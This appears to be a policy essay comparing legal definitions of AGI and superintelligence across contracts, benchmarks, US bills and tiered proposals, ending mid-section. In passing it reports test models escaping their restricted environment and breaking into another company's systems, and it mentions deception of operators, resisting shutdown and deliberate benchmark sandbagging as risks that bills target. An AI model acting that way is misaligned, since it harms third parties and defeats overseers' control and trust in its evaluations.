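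OpenAI and Microsoft tried for years to use AGI as a legal trigger in a contract. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), their agreement let OpenAI's board end Microsoft's rights to later technology by declaring that the company had achieved AGI, but it did not clearly define AGI. In 2023 they added a trigger based on profit, reportedly about $100 billion. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. In April 2026 they replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and its share of revenue until 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares AGI.

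The 2023 trigger was easy to test because an accountant can check a profit figure. It would work very poorly as the threshold for a ban, because a system earns that much only after customers have used it for a long time, and a company that kept its system private might never reach the figure. The expert panel meant that OpenAI would no longer judge its own claim, but the experts would still have needed a definition. Two companies with good lawyers and a shared interest in certainty could not make the term work, even though they could renegotiate whenever they liked, and Congress would find it much harder to revise a statute.

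### The "Levels of AGI" grid

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid that rates AI systems separately on performance and breadth. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, summarises the levels. A general system is "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is "Virtuoso" but narrow. General systems of about 2024 were only "Emerging AGI", the level below Competent.

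The grid suits a tiered law well. A legislature could require reports at Competent, a licence at Expert and a ban at Superhuman, while exempting programs like AlphaGo. The grid also specifies, at least roughly, which humans to use for comparison.

Measuring the upper levels would be expensive, though. A random sample of 100 skilled adults has a 37 percent chance of including nobody who reaches the true 99th percentile (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To be 95 percent sure of including at least one such person, an agency would need to recruit about 300 people for each task. Even then, it would have only a rough estimate of the percentile, and it could not establish from any sample that a system outperforms everyone.

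The grid also has only two categories for breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such measures, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise this and propose five degrees of generality based on the range of tasks a system masters. More degrees would describe real models better, but lawyers could dispute each added boundary.

Google DeepMind has since worked on the missing tests. Its *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) concludes that existing efforts do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people, and it proposes a taxonomy of the abilities an AGI should match. Huxiu lists ten, including attention, learning and social cognition, and says DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests in the five areas where existing tests are weakest. A statute that adopted the grid today would therefore depend on tests that people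 are still developing.

### A test with ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that at least equals the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and provides a test for it. The test follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a division of intelligence into broad abilities that psychologists developed from decades of human test results. It covers ten abilities, each worth up to 10 percentage points, and a system that scores 100 percent counts as AGI.

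| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* described GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI on this basis. In August 2026 the project's page still showed scores for only these two models, so its definition could not readily settle the argument about GPT-6 that began a month later.

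As statutory language, this definition is far better than "human-level AI" because it names the comparison group and drafters could list the ten abilities in a schedule. But a ban on models that score 100 percent would be easy to avoid. A company could leave out vision and hearing, which would cap the score at 80 percent without making the model any worse at writing malware or doing AI research. Leaving the model slow would also keep its score below 100 percent.

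Lowering the threshold creates a different problem because the total is an average. With a threshold of 90 percent, the ban would cover a model that scored full marks on nine abilities but could not form a lasting memory. Some legislators would want that model covered, but it would not be an AGI by the test's definition.

### A scored comparison of definitions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares AGI definitions as candidates for a public standard. The paper uses design science, a research method whose product is a tool or procedure. Its procedure rates one example from each family of definitions as high, partial or low on five criteria:

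| Definition | Clear test | Breadth | Position on autonomy | Comparison standard | Stability over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| "Levels of AGI" | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
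| Efficiency at learning new skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The procedure also records, but does not score, who wrote each definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies the verdict and who can change the rule. OpenAI wrote its charter and can revise it internally, which would matter a great deal if a law adopted the charter's wording.

Aguilera Briones then applies the definitions to a typical claim, that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim could pass the simple human comparison if one accepted the chosen tasks. It failed both the test from Hendrycks and colleagues and the skill-learning test. "Levels of AGI" placed the systems at Emerging, and the economic definition could not be used to settle the claim without evidence about jobs.

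One author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the paper acknowledges that independent raters still need to test the method. The ranking is plausible, but none of the five criteria covers whether a developer can tell before training if a model will meet the definition, and the two top-scoring definitions can be applied only once there is a model to test. Aguilera Briones points out that a definition meant to trigger early protection could reasonably allow more false alarms than one meant to settle whether AGI has arrived.

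The skill-learning definition scores high, but it can quickly become a problem in a statute. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning unfamiliar tasks and created the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure it. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 percent of the hidden problems in the second version. The third version puts a model into abstract games without giving it the rules. Huxiu reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of its levels. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that the foundation that runs the test called this meaningful progress but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". A law that banned AGI and defined it as human-level efficiency on that test would have banned Astra, even though the foundation did not claim Astra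 was AGI.

### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said at a briefing that future observers might date the creation of AGI to "about this model", but left users to judge for themselves (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I think we're there." Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" that no longer triggered anything in a contract, according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

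His colleagues had given other answers in the preceding days. Huxiu reports that chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, and that chief research officer Mark Chen put progress at 80 percent. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, objected to OpenAI's other definition of AGI, systems "generally smarter than humans", asking which humans, at what, and with which tools. Marcus complained that Huang had offered no evidence or definition. But Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* points out that Marcus,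 who helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, then argued from a different list of ten requirements, some of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

All of these people had access to Astra's published results, and some had used Astra itself. They disagreed mainly about what counts as AGI, so more testing would not have settled the matter. If a ban on AGI had been in force, Brockman's remark would have been evidence that OpenAI knowingly broke the law, and Walsh could have testified for the defence. Under such a ban, companies would quickly learn not to call their systems AGI.

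### Superhuman in mathematics, weak elsewhere

AI abilities are much more uneven than a typical person's, so Walsh's comparison to an eight-year-old and Astra's mathematical results can both be accurate. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open mathematical problems, and published proofs that a computer can check. Legal definitions of AGI have to combine such uneven abilities somehow.

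Suppose a model is tested on ten abilities, scaled so that a well-educated adult scores 1 on each. The model scores 4 on both mathematics and programming and 0.5 on the other eight. If the law averages the scores, the model gets 1.2 and beats the adult by 20 percent. If each score is capped at 1, as the scoring by Hendrycks and colleagues in effect requires, the average falls to 0.6. If the law counts abilities, the model reaches the adult's level on two of ten, which is far from "most". If the law requires the model to match the adult on every ability, a single weakness exempts it, and a developer could preserve that weakness on purpose.

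The right rule depends on the harm the law is meant to prevent. If the concern is mass unemployment, it is reasonable to count abilities across many kinds of work. But superhuman ability in just hacking and AI research might be enough to cause a loss of control. A definition that requires generality would then exempt one of the most dangerous systems a company could build. Developers' safety frameworks avoid this problem by testing dangerous abilities separately.

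### Tools and hidden abilities

A model's abilities also depend on the software around it. Huxiu reports that scores on the same set of problems could differ by 37 percentage points depending on the interface. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, but a programmer could connect it to a database to save notes and look them up later. If a legal definition counts such tools, a small company that sells the database might turn a lawful model into a prohibited system, but if it excludes them, a ban would not cover the system people use.

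*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) reviews eleven legal and policy frameworks that deal with AI agents and finds the same confusion. It argues that the definitions mix up a model's capability with the software that lets it act. Definitions based on how advanced a model is therefore cover advanced models that only write text and cannot act by themselves, but miss older models that run in a loop and can change a database. A ban could require evaluators to test each model with the tools available to the public on a given date, so the developer would at least know what to test.

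An ability that nobody has demonstrated is harder to handle in a legal definition. If it doesn't count, a developer can stay within the law by never running the right test. If it does count, the developer has to prove that no prompt, tool or further training would reveal it, which is impossible.

The law could make the question answerable by limiting the compute used in testing. It could count only abilities that testers can bring out using up to 1 percent of the model's original training compute, or 3 × 10²³ operations for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵. A court would then be judging the result of a real test, which also reduces the problem in the *Johnson* case. The developer would still not know the result before training, and better methods might reveal an ability that the test missed a year later.

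### A definition for a study committee

Two texts introduced in the US Senate within two months of each other use similar language for very different purposes. One of them, *S. 2604* (2025), introduced by Senator Mike Rounds on 31 July 2025, would create a Pentagon committee on AGI. It defines AGI as systems with the "potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems designed for specific tasks.

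This wording meets almost none of the requirements for a legal definition. It does not specify which humans or tasks to use as the standard, and "potential" could cover a model that nobody has finished training. But only a committee of senior officials had to follow it. The committee would study how AGI might develop, what rivals were doing, and how the military might use AGI or defend against it.

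Congress enacted a version of the committee that December in the annual defence act. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) requires the committee to prepare for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", but it drops Rounds's definition without replacing it. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used a definition from IBM that requires a system to match people across "any task", a much higher bar than "most cognitive tasks".

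The difference hardly matters here. If the committee reads the term too broadly, its report will have some unnecessary pages, and if it reads the term too narrowly, Congress can ask for more. It matters more that the committee has no dedicated staff or budget and might meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA*. By the end of June 2026, they had found no public sign that the Pentagon had set up the committee. They do warn that undefined terms in a neighbouring section, on assessing AI models, could make it hard for Congress to tell whether the Pentagon has done what that section requires.

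### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of these characteristics: it can operate autonomously for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives; it can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks"; and it can potentially modify itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

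The second characteristic is almost the same as Rounds's definition of AGI. A system that only *matched* people would satisfy it, so what Rounds calls AGI could count as "superintelligence" under the bill if it also had the other two characteristics. The bill's definition resembles the three-part account in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which combines autonomy, generality and intelligence.

The bill places duties on developers of "advanced" AI systems, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It does not ban superintelligence. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Energy would start a programme to test these systems, partly in secret. Skilled attackers would try to break the systems' safeguards, and testers would look for loss of control, deception of operators and usefulness to hostile states. Developers would get a report on the results.

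Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who refused, or released an advanced system without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. It would also assess whether AI might reach superintelligence and propose responses, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

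The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of "advanced" system, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by a joint resolution that became law. This keeps elected legislators in control of who faces the fines, but makes the definition slower to update. This procedure does not apply to the definition of superintelligence, which Congress would have to amend by passing another law.

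MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, supports the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) but regrets that it requires no disclosure before training or internal use. The bill's text is unclear about disclosure before training. A company becomes a covered developer once it takes steps to begin a training run, and the Secretary could then request information. But an "advanced" system is one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company could argue that it has no such system until the run passes that number. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists two cosponsors and no action since the bill went to committee.

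### The same words in a ban

The bill bases fines on a precise number and uses its loose definition of superintelligence where officials only have to study and advise. If the department misjudged how close a model was to superintelligence, it would give Congress poor advice. If the definition determined what companies could build, the same mistake could shut down a lawful product or allow a prohibited one.

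The result would be uncertain for Astra, for example. Early users say it can work on one project for several days, which probably satisfies the first characteristic. Experts disagree about the second. For the third, a prosecutor could point to OpenAI's disclosure in July that models it was testing had escaped their restricted environment and broken into another company's systems. OpenAI could reply that escaping is not self-modification. The prosecutor would then emphasise the words "potentially" and "plausibly", which make the third characteristic very easy to meet.

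Suppose Congress had banned systems that met this definition, with the bill's minimum fine, and a court ruled on 5 December that Astra had met it since its release. OpenAI would owe at least $93 million, even though many experts would have said it had not violated the ban. A large company could afford that. The greater harm would be to careful developers, who would stop well short of the legal limit because they could not tell where it was, while less careful ones would go ahead and expect to win in court.

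*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a later bill from Sanders and Casar, nevertheless uses very similar wording about human cognitive performance in an outright ban.

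## Proposed tier systems whose top tier is prohibited

A standalone ban has to settle every doubtful case with one definition. If the ban is the top tier of several, doubtful systems can be placed one tier below, where developers may still proceed with a permit or an audit. Two detailed proposals, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and a draft treaty from MIRI, have a top tier that is prohibited. A model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, left its top tier for an agency to define. A scheme by Brett Reynolds of Humber Polytechnic goes no further than restricting deployment, but it has the most elaborate test for reaching the top tier.

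### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules. In *Keep the Future Human*, published in March 2025, he argues that companies should build AI tools but should not build AGI until someone can guarantee it is secure. He rejects "human-level AI" as a definition because it does not specify which humans or which abilities. He instead defines AGI as a system that is strong in three properties at once.

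The risk tiers in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* depend on how many of three properties a system has: strong autonomy, strong generality and strong intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Self-driving cars qualify. Strong generality means a wide range of uses, including tasks nobody trained the system for, and a significant ability to learn new tasks. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

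| Tier | Trigger | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None for training; possibly an approved safety case before release, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration for training; safety case and independent audits before release |
| RT-3 (AGI) | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan before training; safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, control and a kill switch before release |
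| RT-4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

Requiring all three properties keeps strong but narrow tools out of the AGI tier. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has only intelligence. If a law instead averaged the three properties on a scale of 0 to 10 and set the AGI threshold at 4, a protein model with 10 for intelligence and 1 for each of the others would average 4 and count as AGI. Under Aguirre's rule, the lowest score determines the tier, so the model could keep improving without changing tier, as long as it stayed under the compute cap.

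The middle tiers also cover a danger that a plain ban on AGI would miss. A program that could only break into computers, but did so at expert level and without supervision, would have two of the three properties, so its developer would have to register it and pass independent audits.

Assigning a real model to a tier takes judgement, and some of Aguirre's examples are surprising. He counts MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns board and video games, as both general and intelligent, which puts it in RT-2. He counts GPT-4 as only general, which puts it in RT-1. MuZero would therefore need an audit before release, while GPT-4 might not. Testers could assess autonomy with long tasks like METR's and intelligence by comparing the model with professionals. But Aguirre does not specify which experts to use or how broad the range of tasks must be, so his objection to "human-level AI" also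 applies to his own definition.

National authorities would approve the plans and safety cases, but the tier table doesn't specify who decides whether a property is strong. Aguirre's proposed liability rules come closer to specifying this. Developers of AGI would be liable for any harm it caused, even if they had not been negligent. A developer could avoid this liability with a safety case showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, which an agency or accredited auditor would have to approve. Companies would help set their own limits, because they would work with non-profits and government agencies to write the standards that define these terms.

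The prohibition depends on compute. The table prohibits "any model that also exceeds" the caps, which could mean every model or only AGI, but Aguirre's plan for enforcing the training cap covers all runs. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would run at the cap on use and reach the training cap in 116 days. Aguirre also counts the compute of any larger model that supplied training data. If a developer spent 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP on one model and 5 × 10²⁶ on a second that learned from its outputs, the second would count as 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP and be prohibited, although neither run passed the cap.

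A developer might train an AGI without coming near the cap, since most of the 2026 Claude models took less than a tenth of 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap as algorithms improve, and SecurityWeek quotes him defending operation counts as "sort of the best thing we have" for spotting dangerous models. His better answer is RT-3, which requires a guarantee of safety that nobody can yet give. But relying on RT-3 makes the ban depend mostly on how officials judge three loosely defined properties.

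The *Governance Framework Figure* (2023), from Aguirre's Future of Life Institute, proposed a tier system with no prohibited tier. It required systems above 10²⁷ FLOP or with "AGI potential" to have an international agency's approval and a formal proof of safety. The 2025 version bans systems above the same compute threshold.

### Levels of concern

The Center for AI Policy published its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2024 as a complete model bill for members of Congress to adopt. The table is based on *RTFB*, a section-by-section account of the bill by the blogger thezvi.

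| Tier | Initial trigger | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Less than 10²⁴ FLOP in the final training run | None |
| Medium concern | At least 10²⁴ FLOP, if no higher tier applies | Register the training plan; test every month; report and stop training at 80 percent on any listed benchmark |
| High concern | That benchmark score, a capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or near the frontier | Separate permits for hardware, training, holding the weights and deployment |
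| Extremely high concern | For a new agency to define within 12 months | For the agency to set within 30 months |

To assign a model to a tier, the agency would need the compute used in its final training run and its monthly test results. GPT-4, trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have started in at least the medium tier. If a model moved up a tier during training, its developer would have to stop training and apply for a permit. A panel of three officials would have 60 days to decide, during which an expensive computing cluster might sit idle.

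Combining compute with compulsory tests is sensible, because the tests can identify a model that is more capable than its size suggests. The 80 percent trigger would have become outdated, though. GPT-4 had already scored above that on MMLU in 2023, so if the list had included a test of that difficulty, almost any good general model today would need four permits. Deliberately lowering a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny would be a crime under the bill, punishable by six months to a year in prison.

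Developers of harmless systems could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. The bill's examples include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. thezvi objects that a company could claim a narrow purpose for a broadly capable model, and argues that the exemption should depend on what the model can do. Jules Robins, another reader of the bill, says that a model that predicts supply and demand, for example, might need to understand much of the world to do it well.

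The top tier has a list of factors for the agency to consider but no definition. The factors include whether a mathematical proof shows that the system is robustly aligned, and whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction or to copy itself. thezvi expects that no system powerful enough for this tier could currently pass, so the tier would work as a ban. The agency would have up to 18 months between defining the tier and setting its deployment rules.

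This structure came out of an argument over an earlier draft. In 2023 the Center for AI Policy proposed that any of several triggers, including a score of 70 percent on MMLU or a trillion tokens of training data, would bring a model under a licensing authority. Commenters pointed out that dozens of versions of Meta's open model Llama 2 already scored above 70 percent and were far from dangerous. Thomas Larsen, the group's director at the time, replied that he had set the figure just above Llama 2's own 68.9 percent. The definition was meant to cover every model the government might need to stop, though the government would allow most of them. He dropped the training data trigger and said the group planned to move to tiers, with only reporting duties for the lowest tier.

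In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, policy analyst Neil Chilson objected that the 2024 bill would require companies to get permits before developing software, even for weather forecasting, and that the agency could easily tighten its rules but hardly ever loosen them. Green-Lowe replied for the Center in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the bill explicitly exempts weather models. As thezvi reads the bill, weather models are exempt from the full application but still require a short form, so Chilson and Green-Lowe are each partly right.

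Green-Lowe's letter does not answer the more serious complaint, about the one-way ratchet. Courts could set aside a stricter definition only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so was safe or that the agency had exceeded its authority. The FRONTIER Act has the opposite ratchet, since its thresholds can only rise. Under either ratchet, officials who found a threshold was wrong might be unable to correct it.

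A year later, the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a successor bill that exempts narrow AI and any developer spending less than $1 billion on training. If 10²⁶ FLOP cost $100 million, the earlier bill's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to about $1 million. The new bill therefore exempts almost everyone who objected to the earlier one, but it also exempts any small developer that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

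### A treaty that counts operations

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), does not need a definition of superintelligence to decide what to prohibit, because inspectors would count computing operations.

| Activity | Status |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Allowed |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with monitoring |
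| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |
| Research that advances AI algorithms | Restricted, however little compute it uses |

The drafters would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do. But with a compute limit, developers know before training whether a model would be prohibited, and assigning it to a tier requires only simple evidence. GPT-4 used about 21 times the permitted compute, and every model on Epoch AI's list of those above 10²⁵ FLOP used at least ten times the limit.

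The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) finds that treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than legislation does. Under MIRI's very low limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer with 15 trillion tokens could train a model of about 11 billion parameters. Monitoring would start at a much lower level and would cover a university group that used 1.2 × 10²² FLOP to train a one-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens. A FLOP count alone does not distinguish a chatbot from a model that designs medicines, so useful narrow tools would depend on exceptions.

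Existing models have separate rules because many of their weights are already public. The drafters consider it impossible to stop people from using these models but feasible to stop large modifications. Ordinary fine-tuning would remain legal. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of company documents takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 0.5% of the limit. A developer that spent a tenth of GPT-4's compute on reinforcement learning would use 21 times the limit. The limit matters because post-training produced the largest jumps in Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models.

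The research restrictions complement the compute limits, which would otherwise become less effective each year as algorithms improved. But they also bring back the problem of definition that counting operations avoids. Suppose a doctoral student finds a way to train small language models on half the usual data, using a single chip. The experiment uses far less than 10²² FLOP, but the method would make every permitted model stronger, so it is the kind of research the drafters want to restrict. Much ordinary machine learning research also aims to make training more efficient. An agency would have to decide which papers count as algorithmic progress, and in the US a ban on publishing them would face a free-speech challenge.

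The treaty's main weakness is that it prohibits models that people have used since 2023 without catastrophe. MIRI's drafters accept that it would give up benefits and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. They chose the thresholds partly because models trained with around 10²² FLOP have so far appeared innocuous, and would let a technical body adjust them as it learned more. This reasoning is coherent for someone who thinks superintelligence could arrive soon and would probably be disastrous, but for anyone less certain of that, GPT-4's record is a good reason to set the limit higher.

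### Breadth and stability

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) criticizes the ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues for giving every ability equal weight and for testing a model only once. A model might score 70 percent on reasoning today and 30 percent tomorrow in a fresh session. Reynolds treats intelligence as a "homeostatic property cluster", a set of abilities and the mechanisms that hold them together under stress. A biological species is such a cluster because reproduction and shared ancestry keep its members' traits together.

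A model therefore gets two scores. The breadth score is a weighted average of the ten abilities, with illustrative weights from 14 percent for reasoning to 6 percent for speed. The stability score combines three measures, each from 0 to 1:

stability = (p × d × e)^(1/3)

Here p is how stable the model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses remains when conditions change, such as when it loses its tools. To find d, testers teach the model new material and check how much it retains after one, three and seven days, in sessions with no access to earlier ones. For e, they give it several attempts at a hard task and measure how steadily its errors fall. The formula multiplies the measures, so a very low value for any one greatly lowers the whole score.

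| Tier | Trigger | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| No tier | Any required score too low | None |
| A | Breadth above 60 percent and stability above 0.75 | Quarterly assessments; transparency reports |
| B | Breadth above 75 percent, stability above 0.85, and d above 0.7 after three days | Independent audits; outside red-teaming; published results |
| C | Breadth above 90 percent, stability above 0.9, and each measure above a level based on human performance | Deployment restrictions; alignment tests; assessment of effects on society |

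GPT-5 scored 57 percent on the original test. Reynolds's weights raise its total to about 64 percent, enough breadth for Tier A, partly because long-term storage, where GPT-5 scored zero, counts for only 7 percent instead of 10. The lower weight is odd, since the neglect of memory was one of Reynolds's complaints, but the stability score makes up for it. Even if p and e were both 0.9, GPT-5 would have to retain more than half of what testers taught it to reach Tier A, and a model that cannot store memories would fail.

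Reynolds argues that requiring both scores makes the test hard to game. Testers would draw the changed conditions at random and publish the random seeds only afterwards, so a developer could not train for them. Attaching a database would not help if the model's performance collapsed without it.

These precautions guard against inflated scores, but a developer could avoid legal duties by making its model retain nothing between sessions, which would keep it out of every tier. The model might still help a novice make a toxin. Reynolds partly addresses this by saying that the framework measures only cognitive generality and that its thresholds are illustrative. Within those limits, the framework is a reasonable test of whether a system is an AGI, but a poor basis for deciding which systems need safeguards.

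The cut-offs are also close together for such noisy measures. Reynolds's formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.85 to 0.94 for a p value of 0.90 from nine retests.

### One model on four ladders

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model matches experts across a broad range of work and can run a software project by itself for a day. It gets full marks on nine of the ten abilities but retains only 5 percent of what it is taught. The company then makes two variants. One is a smaller copy, trained on the original's outputs with 5 × 10²³ FLOP and nearly as capable. The other is the original with a lasting memory added, so it retains 95 percent of what it is taught.

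| | Original | Smaller copy | With lasting memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | RT-3: approval and safety case | RT-3 | RT-3 |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | High concern: permits | Low concern at first | High concern |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Prohibited | Monitored, if only its own run counts | Prohibited |
| Reynolds | No tier | No tier | Tier C, if each measure passes |

The treaty prohibits the original model, while Reynolds's scheme places it in no tier. The model's breadth score is 93 percent, but with p and e at 0.9 its stability is only 0.34. Adding memory raises its stability to 0.92 and moves it to the highest tier, although it could already do the same expert work. The smaller copy shows how much each scheme relies on compute. Under Aguirre's scheme, the copy stays in RT-3 because it is still strong in all three properties. The Center's bill classifies models by the final training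 run, so it would treat the copy as harmless until the agency noticed what the copy could do.

The company would also learn the model's legal status at different times under each proposal. Under the treaty, it would know before training that the original was illegal. Under the Center's bill, it would know that the model was at least of medium concern, and the monthly tests would determine whether the concern was higher. Under Reynolds's scheme, it could not classify the model until at least a week after finishing it, because the memory test takes seven days. Aguirre's RT-3 has the most awkward timing, since the company needs approval before training if the model will be an AGI, but nobody can test for the three properties until the model exists.

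## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and its list of precursor traits

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The sponsors unveiled the full bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate), on 23 September. It would ban superintelligent systems and any system with one of six "precursor" traits, abilities the bill treats as steps towards superintelligence.

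The definition of superintelligence changed in the three weeks between the announcement and the bill. The one-page summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. AGI counts as superintelligence under that wording. The introduced bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

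Dropping "match" probably changes little. If the average adult answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, a model matches that adult with 70 correct answers and exceeds them with 71. The group of people a court uses for the comparison matters far more.

The list of traits is a bigger change. The summary had no such list. It mentioned unauthorised cyberattacks and resisting shutdown only as dangerous capabilities that a new agency would help remove. So the sponsors slightly narrowed their definition of superintelligence but added a second ban that covers much weaker systems.

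### What the bill forbids

Del Schlangen wrote in Reason in November that the Act's main prohibition bars any person from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of the traits. Deployment includes internal use, which matters because a developer can speed up its own research with a model it never releases.

The other verbs extend the ban well beyond AI companies. Anyone who downloads an open model possesses it, while a subscriber who uses a model through a website probably doesn't. An investor who buys newly issued shares in an AI company might be funding a prohibited system.

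The bill would also create a tier below the ban. It would pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

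The approval process could not exempt a developer from the ban. A developer could not release a model capable of automating AI research, however good its safeguards were. The bill is therefore stricter than Aguirre's scheme, which lets developers build an AGI if they guarantee its safety to the government's satisfaction.

People who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. Schlangen reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An engineer who suspected that a planned model would greatly speed up AI research, and trained it anyway, could be guilty without knowing that the model had this trait.

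In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *We Should Treat AI as We Treat Biochemical and Nuclear Weapons*, Casar says the bill is "directly modeled" on the law against nuclear weapons. But the Atomic Energy Act punishes people who *knowingly* take part in developing an atomic weapon, and it defines such a weapon by its principal purpose. Nuclear bombs are built deliberately, whereas AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

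The bill has little chance of passing the current Congress, which Republicans control. It will lapse if it has not passed when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### Why the ban starts before superintelligence

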